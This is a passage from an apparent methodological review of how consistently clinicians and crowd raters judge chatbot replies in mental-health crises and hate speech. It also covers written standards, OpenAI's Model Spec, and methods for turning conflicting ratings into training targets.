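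The "not relevant" category could also have inflated agreement. A clinician who saw no sign of suicide risk and no false alarm marked the first dimension "not relevant," and the form then automatically gave the other four the same rating. Two clinicians who did this would therefore match on all five ratings after making one decision each. Bentley and colleagues tested this by dropping the other four ratings wherever any clinician had marked the first "not relevant," and they also tried a version of alpha that accounts for the order of the grades. These checks gave values between 0.76 and 0.81, so neither the automatic ratings nor the choice of alpha explains the result.

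Feedback during the study did not visibly raise agreement. Alpha was 0.81 after the first 30 conversations, 0.78 after 60 and 0.77 after all 90. Agreement might have fallen further without the feedback, and the training before the study may have helped.

All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test and employed the researchers. Bentley and colleagues warn that people who share an employer may also share its habits and attitude to risk, which could have raised the agreement. Jafari and colleagues instead picked psychiatrists with different specialties and theoretical backgrounds. Comparing the two studies can't show how much of the gap in agreement is due to the clinicians and how much to the form.

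The clinicians' disagreements were less common than the psychiatrists' but often more extreme. In 27.5% of the 229 pairs of ratings that differed, one clinician chose "best practice" and the other chose "high potential for harm." The form makes such disagreements likely because a single serious failing puts the whole dimension in the worst grade. If one clinician thinks the chatbot asked about suicidal thoughts clearly enough and another thinks it didn't, their ratings can be at opposite ends of the scale. Clinicians disagreed most about whether the chatbot guided the user to human care, where 34% of the ratings were not unanimous.

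Agreement may also depend on which chatbot the clinicians are rating, so a reliability figure for one chatbot may not apply to another. Bentley and colleagues noticed in practice rounds that longer replies covering many points were harder to rate consistently. In the main study, alpha was highest for GPT-4o, although the intervals for the three chatbots overlapped. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed most about GPT-5 on boundaries, Grok-4 on empathy and Claude 4 Sonnet on severity of harm.

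### The same clinicians, two kinds of question

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the effect of the raters from the effect of the rating form, because the same three clinicians answered two kinds of question about the same conversations. The benchmark, from the data company Scale AI, has 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each one, clinicians wrote the user's side and edited a list of yes-or-no criteria for judging the reply, such as whether it gives the number of the US crisis line. A language model drafted most of these lists, and the clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria.

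Three licensed clinicians checked the criteria by applying them to replies from four models in 75 of the conversations, and each made 2,908 judgments. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.64 (kappa), and all three agreed on 75% of the criteria.

Rein and colleagues also asked the clinicians whether individual replies were safe, ambiguous or unsafe, and whether they would send them. The clinicians' agreement was close to chance, with a kappa of about 0.03 for safety and 0.05 for sending. Rein and colleagues withdrew these ratings from their results.

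The same clinicians gave both sets of ratings, so their training, employer and outlook can't explain the drop in kappa from 0.64 to almost zero. The higher agreement seems to have come from asking concrete questions. But kappa alone may exaggerate the change. A kappa of 0.05 means that two clinicians agreed a little over half the time if each would have sent half the replies, but 91% of the time if each would have sent 95% of them.

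The 0.64 also needs careful interpretation because it pools criteria that replies almost never met with criteria they almost always met. Clinicians could agree well just by knowing which kind of criterion they were rating. The average kappa across the seven kinds of criteria is 0.43.

| What the criteria covered | Share met | Pairs of clinicians who agreed | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers | 5% | 93% | 0.27 | 0.92 |
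| Crisis resources | 64% | 90% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Avoiding moralizing | 90% | 86% | 0.21 | 0.83 |
| Avoiding harmful suggestions | 85% | 84% | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| De-escalation | 45% | 81% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Compassion | 75% | 80% | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Recognizing the distress | 75% | 75% | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Clinicians agreed most often on disclaimers and crisis resources, where they only had to check whether a reply contained certain content. They agreed least often on compassion, de-escalation and recognizing distress, where they had to judge whether a reply was good enough.

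The high agreement on disclaimers is striking because it covers much the same ground as boundaries, the factor on which Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists agreed least. Asked whether a reply contains a disclaimer, clinicians nearly always give the same answer. Asked how good its boundaries are, they also have to decide how much a missing disclaimer matters. (The 93% is partly due to how rarely replies contained one.)

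Rein and colleagues concluded that clinicians disagreed about whether replies recognized distress because the instructions didn't say whether a reply had to name the danger. Given a criterion such as "identifies that this could be a suicide attempt," some clinicians wanted the reply to state the danger, while others accepted a reply that acted on it without naming it. Subtle distress didn't explain the disagreement, because clinicians agreed slightly less often when the user stated distress openly (74%) than when the user only hinted at it (79%). Quoting the user's own words in the criterion made no difference either.

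Raters A and C disagreed about boundaries in nearly the same way, with one accepting an implicit signal and the other requiring an explicit statement. Jafari and colleagues call their case an irreducible conflict of values, while Rein and colleagues call theirs a gap in the instructions that they would fix first in a revision. Clarifying the wording and collecting new ratings, as described earlier, would help show which explanation is right. Even if clinicians then apply the rule consistently, some may still disagree with it.

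### The user's danger and the chatbot's conduct

In *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians, some of them trainees, rated both the user's risk and the chatbot's behavior in 151 conversations that could involve suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse. At least three clinicians rated each conversation.

| What the clinicians judged | Pairs who gave the same answer |
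|---|---|
| How severe the user's risk was | 75% |
| How severe the user's suicide risk was | 66% |
| How well the chatbot explored the risk | 82% |
| The chatbot's clinical judgment | 98% |

Clinicians apparently agree much more about what the chatbot did than about how much danger the user was in. However, these are raw percentages, and the 98% may be high simply because nearly every answer was a pass. The average score for clinical judgment was 99.8 out of 100 in the main test of 125 chatbot configurations, and the chatbots in the clinicians' sample may have done about as well.

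The agreement figure for exploring risk is more useful because chatbots' scores varied much more on it, averaging 80 and ranging from 22 to 93. Agreement on exploring risk was still higher than agreement on severity, even though the severity figure included some easy matches. Clinicians graded all four risks in every conversation, so agreeing that a conversation about drinking contained no domestic violence counted as a match.

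Clinicians who disagree about how much danger a user is in might therefore still agree fairly well on whether the chatbot asked the right questions.

### OpenAI's 71 to 77%

OpenAI's experts agreed 71 to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, which OpenAI calls fair reliability. But this is raw agreement, which includes agreement expected by chance, and that depends on how many replies the experts found undesirable. The table gives kappa, which corrects for chance, for two possible cases. If half the replies were undesirable, chance agreement is 50%, and if 30% were, it is 58%.

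| Share of replies that are undesirable | Kappa at 71% agreement | Kappa at 77% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 30% | 0.31 | 0.45 |

Bentley and colleagues' clinicians agreed more than OpenAI's experts did, even though they had four possible ratings instead of two. But OpenAI's experts had a harder task. They rated conversations that the company describes as challenging, and they came from a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practiced in 60 countries, so they had no common employer or national guidelines. "Desirable" is also a broad judgment, closer to whether a clinician would send a reply than to whether the reply names a crisis line.

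These judgments help determine how safe a new model appears. In the same project, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39 to 52% fewer undesirable ones from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI also worked with clinicians to build tests that it runs on models before release, as it did for HealthBench, its benchmark for medical conversations. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, that covers both emergencies and everyday problems such as a difficult relationship.

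### Checklists and overall judgment

Concrete criteria are useful only if they measure what matters to users. Rein and colleagues compared each clinician's checklist answers with whether that clinician would send the reply. Replies the clinician would send met 67% of the criteria on average, compared with 58% for replies the clinician would not send. If we pick one reply of each kind at random, the one the clinician would send has the higher checklist score only 63% of the time, counting ties as half.

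The link may be weak because answers to the question about sending were unreliable, as the low kappa suggests. Other possible reasons are that clinicians care about things the checklist leaves out, or that one bad sentence can outweigh nine criteria that a reply meets. Rein and colleagues accept that their score counts the criteria a reply meets and that its link to good care is unproven.

A checklist also contains decisions that other experts might not accept. Bentley and colleagues based theirs on clinical guidelines, outside feedback and recent research, including a 2025 study by McBain and colleagues that compared language models with expert clinicians on suicide risk. The clinicians in the Bentley study applied the finished checklist, so high agreement among them shows only that they could apply it consistently.

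Suppose the chatbot in the running example answers the medicine question correctly and adds the number of a crisis line (rung 1). Under Bentley and colleagues' standard, this reply has a high potential for harm, because the user showed signs of risk and the chatbot didn't ask about them. On Jafari and colleagues' scale for severity of harm, the same reply could get a 5, the top grade, which describes a reply that has no foreseeable harm and points the user to crisis lines. Even if the clinicians within each group agreed perfectly, the two tests would still give different results on whether the reply was safe.

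## How far written standards, training and discussion raise agreement

The clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study agreed well when they used a detailed form, but nobody tested how well they would have agreed without it. Researchers can measure the effect of a written standard by randomly assigning raters to different instructions and having them all judge the same cases. Two teams did this with hate speech, and their results seem at first to conflict.

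### Giving an opinion or applying a policy

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of collecting ratings. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own view. In prescriptive annotation, they apply a written policy, even if they disagree with it.

If a developer asked raters for their opinions, a split vote may be what the developer wanted to learn about, and a low kappa shows only that people see the matter differently. A split among raters who were asked to apply a policy means that somebody misread the policy or that the policy is unclear. Röttger and colleagues complain that the instructions for most datasets neither invite opinions nor spell out a policy. They class Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings as clearly descriptive, meaning that raters were asked for their opinions, so the low agreement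 in that dataset is not in itself a sign of bad work.

The experiment used 60 crowd workers in the UK, divided into three groups of 20. Every group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The table gives average raw agreement and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| Question | Guidance | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | Give your own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
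| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Röttger and colleagues used hard posts, taking from an older dataset only those on which three earlier raters had split two to one. Differences in how rare the less common answer was don't explain the gap in kappa, because the published figures imply that this answer made up 17 to 21% of the labels in every group.

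The detailed guidelines seem to account for most of the increase in agreement. Raters given a short definition answered the same question as those given the guidelines, but agreed with each other no more than people giving their own opinions did. The guidelines group's prompt also asked raters to disregard their personal feelings, which the short-definition prompt did not, but one extra sentence is unlikely to have raised kappa from 0.15 to 0.78. A bigger limitation is that the researchers measured how often raters matched each other, not how often they read the guidelines correctly.

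### What a short definition changes

Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, found that showing people a definition did little to make their ratings more reliable. They asked 56 people to judge 20 German tweets about refugees. Twenty-five saw Twitter's rule on hateful conduct at the start and again above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition. Everyone said whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was on a six-point scale. Agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 and was not consistently higher among those who saw the rule.

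Twitter's two-sentence rule prohibited promoting violence against people, or attacking or threatening them, on grounds such as race or religion, but it didn't define "attack." Ross and colleagues give the example of "the refugees will live off our money," which is a generalization and perhaps unfair. Someone unsure whether that is hate speech will probably still be unsure after reading the rule.

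The results of the two experiments are therefore fairly consistent. Short definitions didn't raise agreement in either, and only Röttger and colleagues tested detailed guidelines. The studies used different languages, posts and agreement coefficients, and 20 tweets is a small sample, so the match is only suggestive.

The definition did change people's answers about banning. People who didn't see it called 40% of the tweets hate speech but wanted to ban only 18%, so in at least 23% of their ratings they called a tweet hate speech but opposed banning it. People who saw the definition called 33% of the tweets hate speech and wanted to ban 33%, and their answers to the two questions differed less than 4% of the time.

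Ross and colleagues conclude that people partly aligned their opinions with the definition. The wording may explain why, because the definition states what Twitter doesn't allow. Anyone who decided that a tweet fit it had more or less decided that Twitter should ban the tweet. The same problem can arise in any graded-response system whose standard defines severity by the response, as Ji and colleagues' severity levels do. Raters then can't report that a post is hateful but should stay up.

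### Splitting a judgment into items

A detailed standard usually replaces one broad question with several narrower ones, gives examples for the grades, and includes a rule for combining the answers. In the running example, a developer could ask raters whether the user has talked about death or being a burden, and whether the user has asked about a possible method. The standard could include a sample conversation for each rung and tell raters to choose at least rung 2 if either answer is yes.

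Narrow questions aren't always easier to agree on. The Credibility Coalition, a project that looks for systematic ways to judge news articles, tested 16 of them. *A Structured Response to Misinformation* (Zhang, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2018) describes how six annotators used a written guide to assess 40 widely shared articles about climate science and public health. Eight of the questions concerned an article's content, such as its tone or whether the title represented the article. The rest concerned its context, such as the advertising or the reputation of the sources it cited.

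Atreja and colleagues report an alpha of 0.85 for the reputation of cited sources. No other context indicator passed 0.67, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. Alpha was 0.37 for whether the title represented the article, and below 0.5 for each of five logical fallacies.

Raters may find it easier to agree on reputation because they share outside knowledge about it. Most people who study journalism, for example, know which medical journals are respected. They have no similar knowledge to help them judge whether a title represents its article. *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment*, a 2020 study of news ratings, gave raters six ways in which a title can be unrepresentative, including taking a different stance from the article and overstating its conclusions. Splitting the judgment this way made the disagreement smaller and easier to locate, but nearly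 all headlines simplify, so each rater still has to decide how much overstatement is too much.

As with the violence checklist, the most reliable items may not be the most useful ones. Zhang and colleagues found no significant link between the number of ads on a page and how credible experts considered the article. The annotators' opinion that the ads were placed aggressively did seem to distinguish credible articles from the rest. According to *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment Using Textual Credibility Signals* (2024), only two content indicators remained in the project's statistical model, a clickbait title and the slippery slope fallacy. If slippery slope was one of the five fallacies with low alphas, a developer who dropped every unreliable item would have lost one of the two. (With 40 articles and 16 indicators, chance could also have picked the survivors.)

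A checklist may help even when answers to its items are unreliable. Zhang and colleagues' annotators gave overall credibility ratings closer to the experts' after working through the questions. Perhaps the questions made them read more carefully.

### Reference examples and rules for combining items

Reference examples give raters a shared point of comparison, like the standard sound in a loudness experiment, and they help most when they are close to the line between two grades. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company chooses examples for the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. Each example is a short prompt, usually with one reply that complies with the Spec and one that doesn't. The prompt is often a hard case near an important boundary.

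Good examples are hard to write. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many examples in the October 2026 version have overdetermined answers. If a reply is wrong for four reasons, a reader can't tell which would have been enough. Similarly, a sample conversation in which a user threatens to swallow a whole bottle of pills tonight would be an easy illustration of rung 4, but it wouldn't help raters decide what to do about someone who feels like a burden and asks whether a medicine is safe.

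A rule that lets a single "yes" decide the outcome, as in DICES, can also turn small disagreements into large ones. Suppose a standard lists ten warning signs and a conversation contains none of them, but each rater wrongly ticks each sign 3% of the time. Two raters will agree on any one sign 94% of the time. If a single tick is enough to escalate the conversation, each rater will escalate it 26% of the time, and the two will disagree 39% of the time. Requiring two ticks cuts that disagreement to about 7%, but the system would then fail to escalate a conversation in which the user shows only one serious sign.

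Sometimes written criteria contradict each other. In *CoVal*, an OpenAI project (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), about 1,000 people from 19 countries rated chatbots' replies to contested questions and wrote criteria for them. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some criteria excluded religious commentary unless the user wanted it, while others called for relevant Islamic context.

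The researchers tried two ways of turning such criteria into a score. One was a weighted sum of all the criteria, about 15 per question. The other counted how many of up to four highly rated, compatible criteria a reply met. Both scores matched the crowd's overall ranking for about three-quarters of pairs of replies, but matched an individual's preference only a little over 60% of the time. The short list is easier to apply, but it avoids conflicts between criteria by leaving out one side, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

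OpenAI's Model Spec gives the model a list of considerations about side effects, such as avoiding irreversible actions and keeping actions proportionate to the objective, and leaves the model to balance them rather than follow a fixed rule. This is more flexible than counting how many criteria an action meets, but two people who check the same action against the list could weigh the considerations differently.

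*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters hardly ever record which parts of a long standard they relied on, and proposes that they note the guidelines they applied to each case along with the label. When two raters disagree, a developer could then see whether they applied different rules or read the same rule differently.

### Training and discussion

Raters need time to learn detailed standards and to look things up in them as they work. Atreja and colleagues note that the codebook Google gives to people who rate websites is more than 170 pages long, and Röttger and colleagues cite a leaked set of Facebook guidelines that ran to 300 pages.

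Studies usually train all their raters, so it is hard to say how much training raises agreement. Ji and colleagues' annotators remained inconsistent even after extensive training, and regular feedback didn't visibly raise agreement among Bentley and colleagues' clinicians. But neither project had an untrained group for comparison.

Discussion seems a natural way to raise agreement, since people who explain their grades to each other can correct mistakes. In the largest test covered here, *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman recruited 3,048 people in Phoenix, Arizona, for 509 mock juries of about six people. Each person first judged punitive damages individually, and then the jury discussed the case and reached a verdict.

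Deliberation made large dollar awards larger and small ones smaller, so the awards varied more than the jurors' own judgments had and were no more predictable. In 21% of cases, the jury's verdict was at least as high as the highest figure any of its members had chosen beforehand.

Psychologists call this group polarization. People who already lean one way hear mostly arguments for that side and feel social pressure in the same direction, so the group ends up further along than its members started. Dollar awards give it plenty of room, because they can't go below zero but have no upper limit. Schkade and colleagues report that juries used a bounded punishment scale quite effectively. They also concede that, without an independent theory of the right award, nobody can prove that the larger awards were worse. (Exxon supported this study too.)

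A five-rung ladder limits how far a group can move, but polarization could still mislead a developer who measures agreement only within panels. Suppose one panel of three raters starts at rungs 2, 2 and 3 for the running example, and another starts at 2, 3 and 3. After discussion, everyone on the first panel chooses rung 2 and everyone on the second chooses rung 3. Agreement within each panel is now perfect, but of the 9 possible pairs with one rater from each panel, 4 matched before the discussion and none match after it. A developer who wants to know whether discussion makes labels more consistent has to compare panels that never spoke to each other.

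There is less evidence about people who rate content. In Röttger and colleagues' overview of 11 abuse datasets, one team discussed disagreements to resolve them, another had an expert settle them, and a third used group adjudication led by experts. The overview doesn't report agreement before and after these steps, or show whether a second group would have reached the same labels.

Discussion is more clearly useful for finding faults in a standard. Before their experiment, Ross and colleagues rated several hundred tweets themselves and got an alpha of only 0.38, even though they knew the common definitions of hate speech. When they discussed the results, they found that the definitions were ambiguous. The clinicians in Lyu and colleagues' study similarly used disagreements to decide what "self-harm" should include. A team can write such conclusions into the standard, so that raters who weren't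 part of the discussion can use them too.

This use of discussion needs a safeguard against polarization. Schkade and colleagues cite earlier research in which just seeing other people's views had a similar amplifying effect, so raters should probably record their own grades and reasons before they see anyone else's.

### Consistency and acceptance

As with Bentley and colleagues' checklist, high agreement under a policy shows that raters can apply it consistently, not that anyone thinks the policy is right.

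Raters can apply guidelines consistently without agreeing with them, as an experiment by Röttger and colleagues illustrates. The researchers assigned raters to groups at random, so those who applied the detailed guidelines probably had personal views as divided as those of the raters who gave their own opinions. Pairs of raters in the opinion group disagreed 26% of the time. An 85–15 split on every post would produce that rate, and if the splits varied between posts, the average minority would be larger. So even if the guidelines had matched the majority view on every post, they would have gone against the views of at least 15% of people on average. The guideline group's kappa of 0.78 does not measure this disagreement.

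Whoever writes the policy therefore settles the disagreement in advance. Röttger and colleagues warn that this can leave out minority views, especially if marginalized people don't help write the policy.

Even if all of this is true, a public, stable rule can still be useful, as OpenAI argues in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*. Published rules let people coordinate even when they disagree, and a company that wants to change its rules has to do so openly. Users can tell whether a surprising behavior is a mistake or a decision. Specific rules also reduce variation across similar prompts. Without a rule, the answer to the running example might depend on small differences in wording, and nobody could point to a written rule and argue that it should change.

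This supports having a written standard more than it supports trusting any particular one. If a rule is too lenient about indirect signs of suicidal thoughts, a system that applies it consistently will under-respond to every user who shows them, whereas with inconsistent raters some of those users would have received help. The benefits of publishing the rule also depend on someone reading the complaints and being willing to revise it.

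Whether people accept a policy needs a separate test. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people ranked four possible replies to each of several prompts. The prompts were chosen because the ideal reply was a matter of opinion. A language model then ranked the same replies by how well they followed the Model Spec. The people's rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI changed some parts of the Spec as a result and left others unchanged.

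The 80% match is only weak evidence that people accept the Spec. The participants never read it, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Some of the match could come from that training rather than from the Spec. OpenAI also calls the Spec "inherently underspecified," meaning that a different model could produce a different ranking from the same text.

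### OpenAI's shift from rules to judgment

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values. Its models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and transparent, respect human agency and show care. The company retired most of the detailed style guidance so that style can adapt to what people prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An earlier version, described in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, had sections on being warm and empathetic by default and on formatting, such as when to use bullet points.

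The Spec still sets fixed limits where people need protection, but most of its rules are defaults that users and developers can change (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A model should still approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks it to take a side.

OpenAI made the change because models increasingly have to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Detailed rules can also become unnecessary. OpenAI once told its models to show their working before answering hard calculations, but later models learned to do so without the instruction. A fixed style could also harm someone in distress. A reply with neat bullet points might suit one user and seem cold to another, and formatting rules can't predict which.

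The drawback is that raters agree less about general qualities than about specific content, as Rein and colleagues found. They may disagree about whether a reply shows care, which in the new Spec includes attending to people's circumstances and following social and professional norms. In the running example, two raters could both be applying the Spec when one argues that care requires asking about the user's safety and the other argues that respect for human agency requires answering the question without prying.

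Mowshowitz objects that the revision went beyond style and also removed or reduced passages about kindness, curiosity and loving humanity, which a company might well want to keep as commitments. Still, Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice, so the revision is a modest step rather than a switch from rules to judgment.

It also reveals little about how OpenAI grades suicide risk, because the company has separate, detailed guides for mental health conversations. Separate guides make sense because raters need specific criteria for decisions such as whether to bring in a human. Without consistent ratings, one person can get help while another in the same situation doesn't. The right tone depends on the reader, so forcing raters to agree on it could make the chatbot worse.

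## Turning conflicting ratings into a training target

Even under a detailed standard, raters will split on some cases, and a developer who trains a system on those cases still needs a target for each one. Suppose ten raters choose these rungs for the running example, in which a distressed user asks about a medicine:

1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4

Four of the raters want the chatbot to answer and add information about support, while three want it to bring in a human. The usual rules for combining ratings give four different training targets.

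| Aggregation rule | Target |
|---|---|
| Most common choice | 1 |
| Median | 2 |
| Mean | 2.3 |
| Most severe choice | 4 |

The most common choice is rung 1, although six of the ten raters chose a stronger response. Taking the most severe choice reduces the risk of missing an emergency, but it lets one rater decide, and false alarms become more common as the panel grows. If each rater independently has a 5% chance of mistakenly choosing rung 4 for a harmless message, a panel of three would send 14% of harmless messages to a human, and a panel of ten would send 40%.

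### The quantile rule

These rules ignore how much each kind of mistake costs. Let U be the cost of each rung of under-response and V the cost of each rung of over-response. Raising the response from rung r to the next rung adds V for every rater who chose r or lower, and saves U for every rater who chose something higher. If F(r) is the share of raters at r or below, the stronger response is cheaper when:

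U × (1 − F(r)) > V × F(r)

which is the same as:

F(r) < U / (U + V)

We therefore choose the lowest rating r at which F(r) reaches U / (U + V). This is a quantile of the ratings, and it is the median when U and V are equal.

In the example, F is 0.4 at rung 1, 0.6 at rung 2, 0.7 at rung 3 and 1 at rung 4. If the penalty for under-response is twice the penalty for over-response, the target is the lowest rung where F reaches 2/3, which is rung 3. If it is three times the penalty, F has to reach 3/4, so the target is rung 4. Adding up the penalties over all ten raters gives the same targets.

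| Response | Total cost, equal costs | Under-response costs double | Under-response costs triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rung 0 | 23 | 46 | 69 |
| Rung 1 | 13 | 26 | 39 |
| Rung 2 | **11** | 18 | 25 |
| Rung 3 | 13 | **16** | 19 |
| Rung 4 | 17 | 17 | **17** |

The best choice switches from rung 3 to rung 4 at a ratio of about 2.3, so a developer who thinks under-response is "two or three times as bad" as over-response still can't tell which rung to target. A single rating can also change the target. If the rater who chose rung 3 had chosen rung 4, the target at a ratio of two would be rung 4 instead of rung 3.

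The rule assumes that each extra rung of error adds the same penalty. If the penalty instead grows with the square of the error, rung 3 has the lowest penalty even at a ratio of three.

### Counting caution twice

The quantile rule treats the ten ratings as guesses about one right answer. That is reasonable if raters disagree because they guess differently about the user. But if they agree about the user and disagree about how bad each outcome would be, their ratings already reflect those judgments.

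Suppose all ten raters think there is a 30% chance that the user is in danger, and the only options are rung 2 and rung 4. Five raters think missing a danger is three times as bad as a false alarm, so they choose rung 4 (0.3 × 3 is more than 0.7). The other five think the two mistakes are equally bad, so they choose rung 2. The developer uses the average of the two ratios, which is two.

Based on the raters' shared estimate of the danger, the developer should choose rung 2, because 0.3 × 2 is less than 0.7. But the quantile rule gives rung 4, because only half of the raters voted for rung 2 and the rule requires two-thirds. This counts the cautious raters' concern twice, once in their votes and again in the ratio.

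A developer can avoid this by asking separately how likely the danger is and what the chatbot should do, and then applying the ratio once. But someone still has to choose the ratio, which these raters disagreed about.

### Methods that keep more of the ratings

A single target discards most of what the ten raters said. Several methods keep more of it.

| Method | Input | Computation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
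| Dawid-Skene | Each rater's grades, with the rater's identity | Estimate each rater's error rates and the true grades in turn | A probability for each possible true grade |
| Soft labels | The share of raters who chose each grade | Train a model to reproduce the shares | A predicted share for each grade |
| One output per rater | Each rater's grades, with the rater's identity | Train shared layers that read the text, plus a separate output for each rater | A predicted grade from each rater |
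| Jury learning | Grades, identities and traits, plus a jury chosen by the developer | Predict each juror's grade and combine them | A verdict and the predicted votes |
| Distributional preference model | Choices between pairs of replies | Fit a range of possible scores to each reply | A distribution of scores for each reply |

The oldest method, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, starts from a rough guess at the true grades, such as the majority answer. It uses that guess to estimate, for each true grade, how often each rater gives each possible grade. It then uses these error rates to improve the guess, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

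One reliable rater can outweigh two unreliable ones. Suppose half of all cases need a human, rater A judges this correctly 95% of the time, and raters B and C do so 60% of the time. If A says yes and the others say no, the odds that the case needs a human are (0.95 / 0.05) × (0.4 / 0.6)², or about 8.4 to 1, a probability of 89%. The method can also use the ratings of someone who always grades one rung too high, much as the models of rater harshness do.

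Dawid-Skene works well when there is a true grade and raters make errors independently. If seven of the ten raters routinely choose rung 1 for indirect signs of suicidal thoughts and three routinely choose rung 4, the method will probably assign the three low reliability, even though they might be the only ones who recognize the signs.

### Soft labels

The soft label for the running example is 0.4 for rung 1, 0.2 for rung 2, 0.1 for rung 3 and 0.3 for rung 4. The developer trains a model to predict these shares, usually by minimizing the cross-entropy:

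loss = −Σ p(r) × log q(r)

Here p(r) is the share of raters who chose rung r and q(r) is the model's prediction. The loss is lowest when the two match. The developer can then apply the quantile rule to the predictions and later change the cost ratio without retraining the model.

Soft labels treat careless errors the same as considered opinions. They are also imprecise for any one case, since a 30% share among ten raters is compatible with a share of about 11% to 60% among all possible raters. A model can smooth out some of this noise by learning from many similar cases. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) object in *Jury Learning* that a soft label shows how much raters disagreed but not who disagreed or why.

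In Learning with Disagreements, a series of shared tasks, teams build systems for the same datasets to test how well models can predict such splits. In the second edition, *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), teams had to predict how raters' labels were distributed on subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech and misogyny. The third, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), added the task of predicting each rater's answer. Its datasets covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and logical inference, so the results are only indirect evidence about ratings of harm.

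The three best systems for predicting the split first predicted each rater's answer and then added the answers up. The winning team gave a language model as many examples of a rater's past answers as would fit, and found that adding the rater's demographic traits made almost no difference. Such traits also explained little in the harm ratings discussed earlier.

Predicting individual raters' answers was still hard. On irony, where 506 people had rated an average of about 186 items each, the winning system got 28.9% of answers wrong, while always guessing the most common answer got 31.6% wrong. No other team beat that guess by a significant margin. Every rater in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't show whether a system could predict the answers of someone new.

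### One output per rater

In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) trained a model with a separate output for each rater. All the outputs share the layers that read the text, so the output for a rater who labeled only a few posts also draws on what the model learned from the other raters. To get a single label, the developer takes a vote among the outputs.

They tested the new model on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 raters had labeled as hateful or not, with about three raters per post. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hateful posts a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct, was 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. On a second dataset, labeled for six emotions, the new model did better on only two, partly because many raters had labeled too few examples.

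The model with separate outputs had the higher F1 score because fewer of its alarms were false (41%, against 50% for the majority-label model). But it caught 60% of the posts that most raters called hateful, while the majority-label model caught 69%. A developer who considers missing hateful posts worse than raising false alarms might prefer the majority-label model, or might keep the separate outputs and flag a post even when fewer than half of them label it hateful.

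The variance of the predicted votes tracked real disagreement between raters better than ordinary measures of a model's confidence did. This variance averaged 0.17 when the model got the majority label wrong and 0.05 when it got the label right, so Davani and colleagues suggest sending posts to human moderators when the predicted votes are divided.

Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, group raters who tend to agree and train one output per group. They tested this method on 40 datasets in 18 languages. On 13 hate speech datasets, it averaged an F1 score of 73.9, compared with 61.2 for models trained on majority labels.

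The median gain across the 13 datasets was much smaller, at 6.4 points. Three datasets account for three-quarters of the gap, and on those the majority-label models seem to have failed. On the isiZulu dataset, all three raters agreed on 81% of the posts, yet the majority-label model scored 21. On the English dataset, it scored 47.4, about what a program would get by labeling every post "not hateful."

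Grouping raters contributed little. On the six hate speech datasets with enough raters to form groups, grouped outputs averaged 72.1, compared with 71.5 for separate outputs for each rater. Grouping helped much more when the researchers trained a separate model for each rater or group (70.4 with grouping, 62.3 without), because raters with few labels no longer had their own models. The evidence therefore supports keeping raters' answers separate during training, but gives less guidance on whether to group them.

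Modeling individuals helps more clearly with ratings of harm. Li and colleagues gave language models 100 of a person's harm ratings as examples and tested them on 50 other prompts. GPT-5's predictions were off by an average of 0.195 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.256 when the examples were average ratings instead. But few people would rate 100 prompts before using a chatbot, and even with those ratings the error was about a fifth of the scale. Some of that error may come from people's own inconsistency, which no model could predict.

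### Choosing a jury

Once a model can predict each rater's ratings, the developer can decide whose predictions count. In Gordon and colleagues' system, the developer specifies the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men, divided equally among four ethnic groups. The system repeatedly draws a jury with that makeup from the raters in the dataset, predicts each juror's rating, and averages the jury's ratings. The verdict is the median of these averages. The system can also find the smallest change in the jury's makeup that would reverse the verdict.

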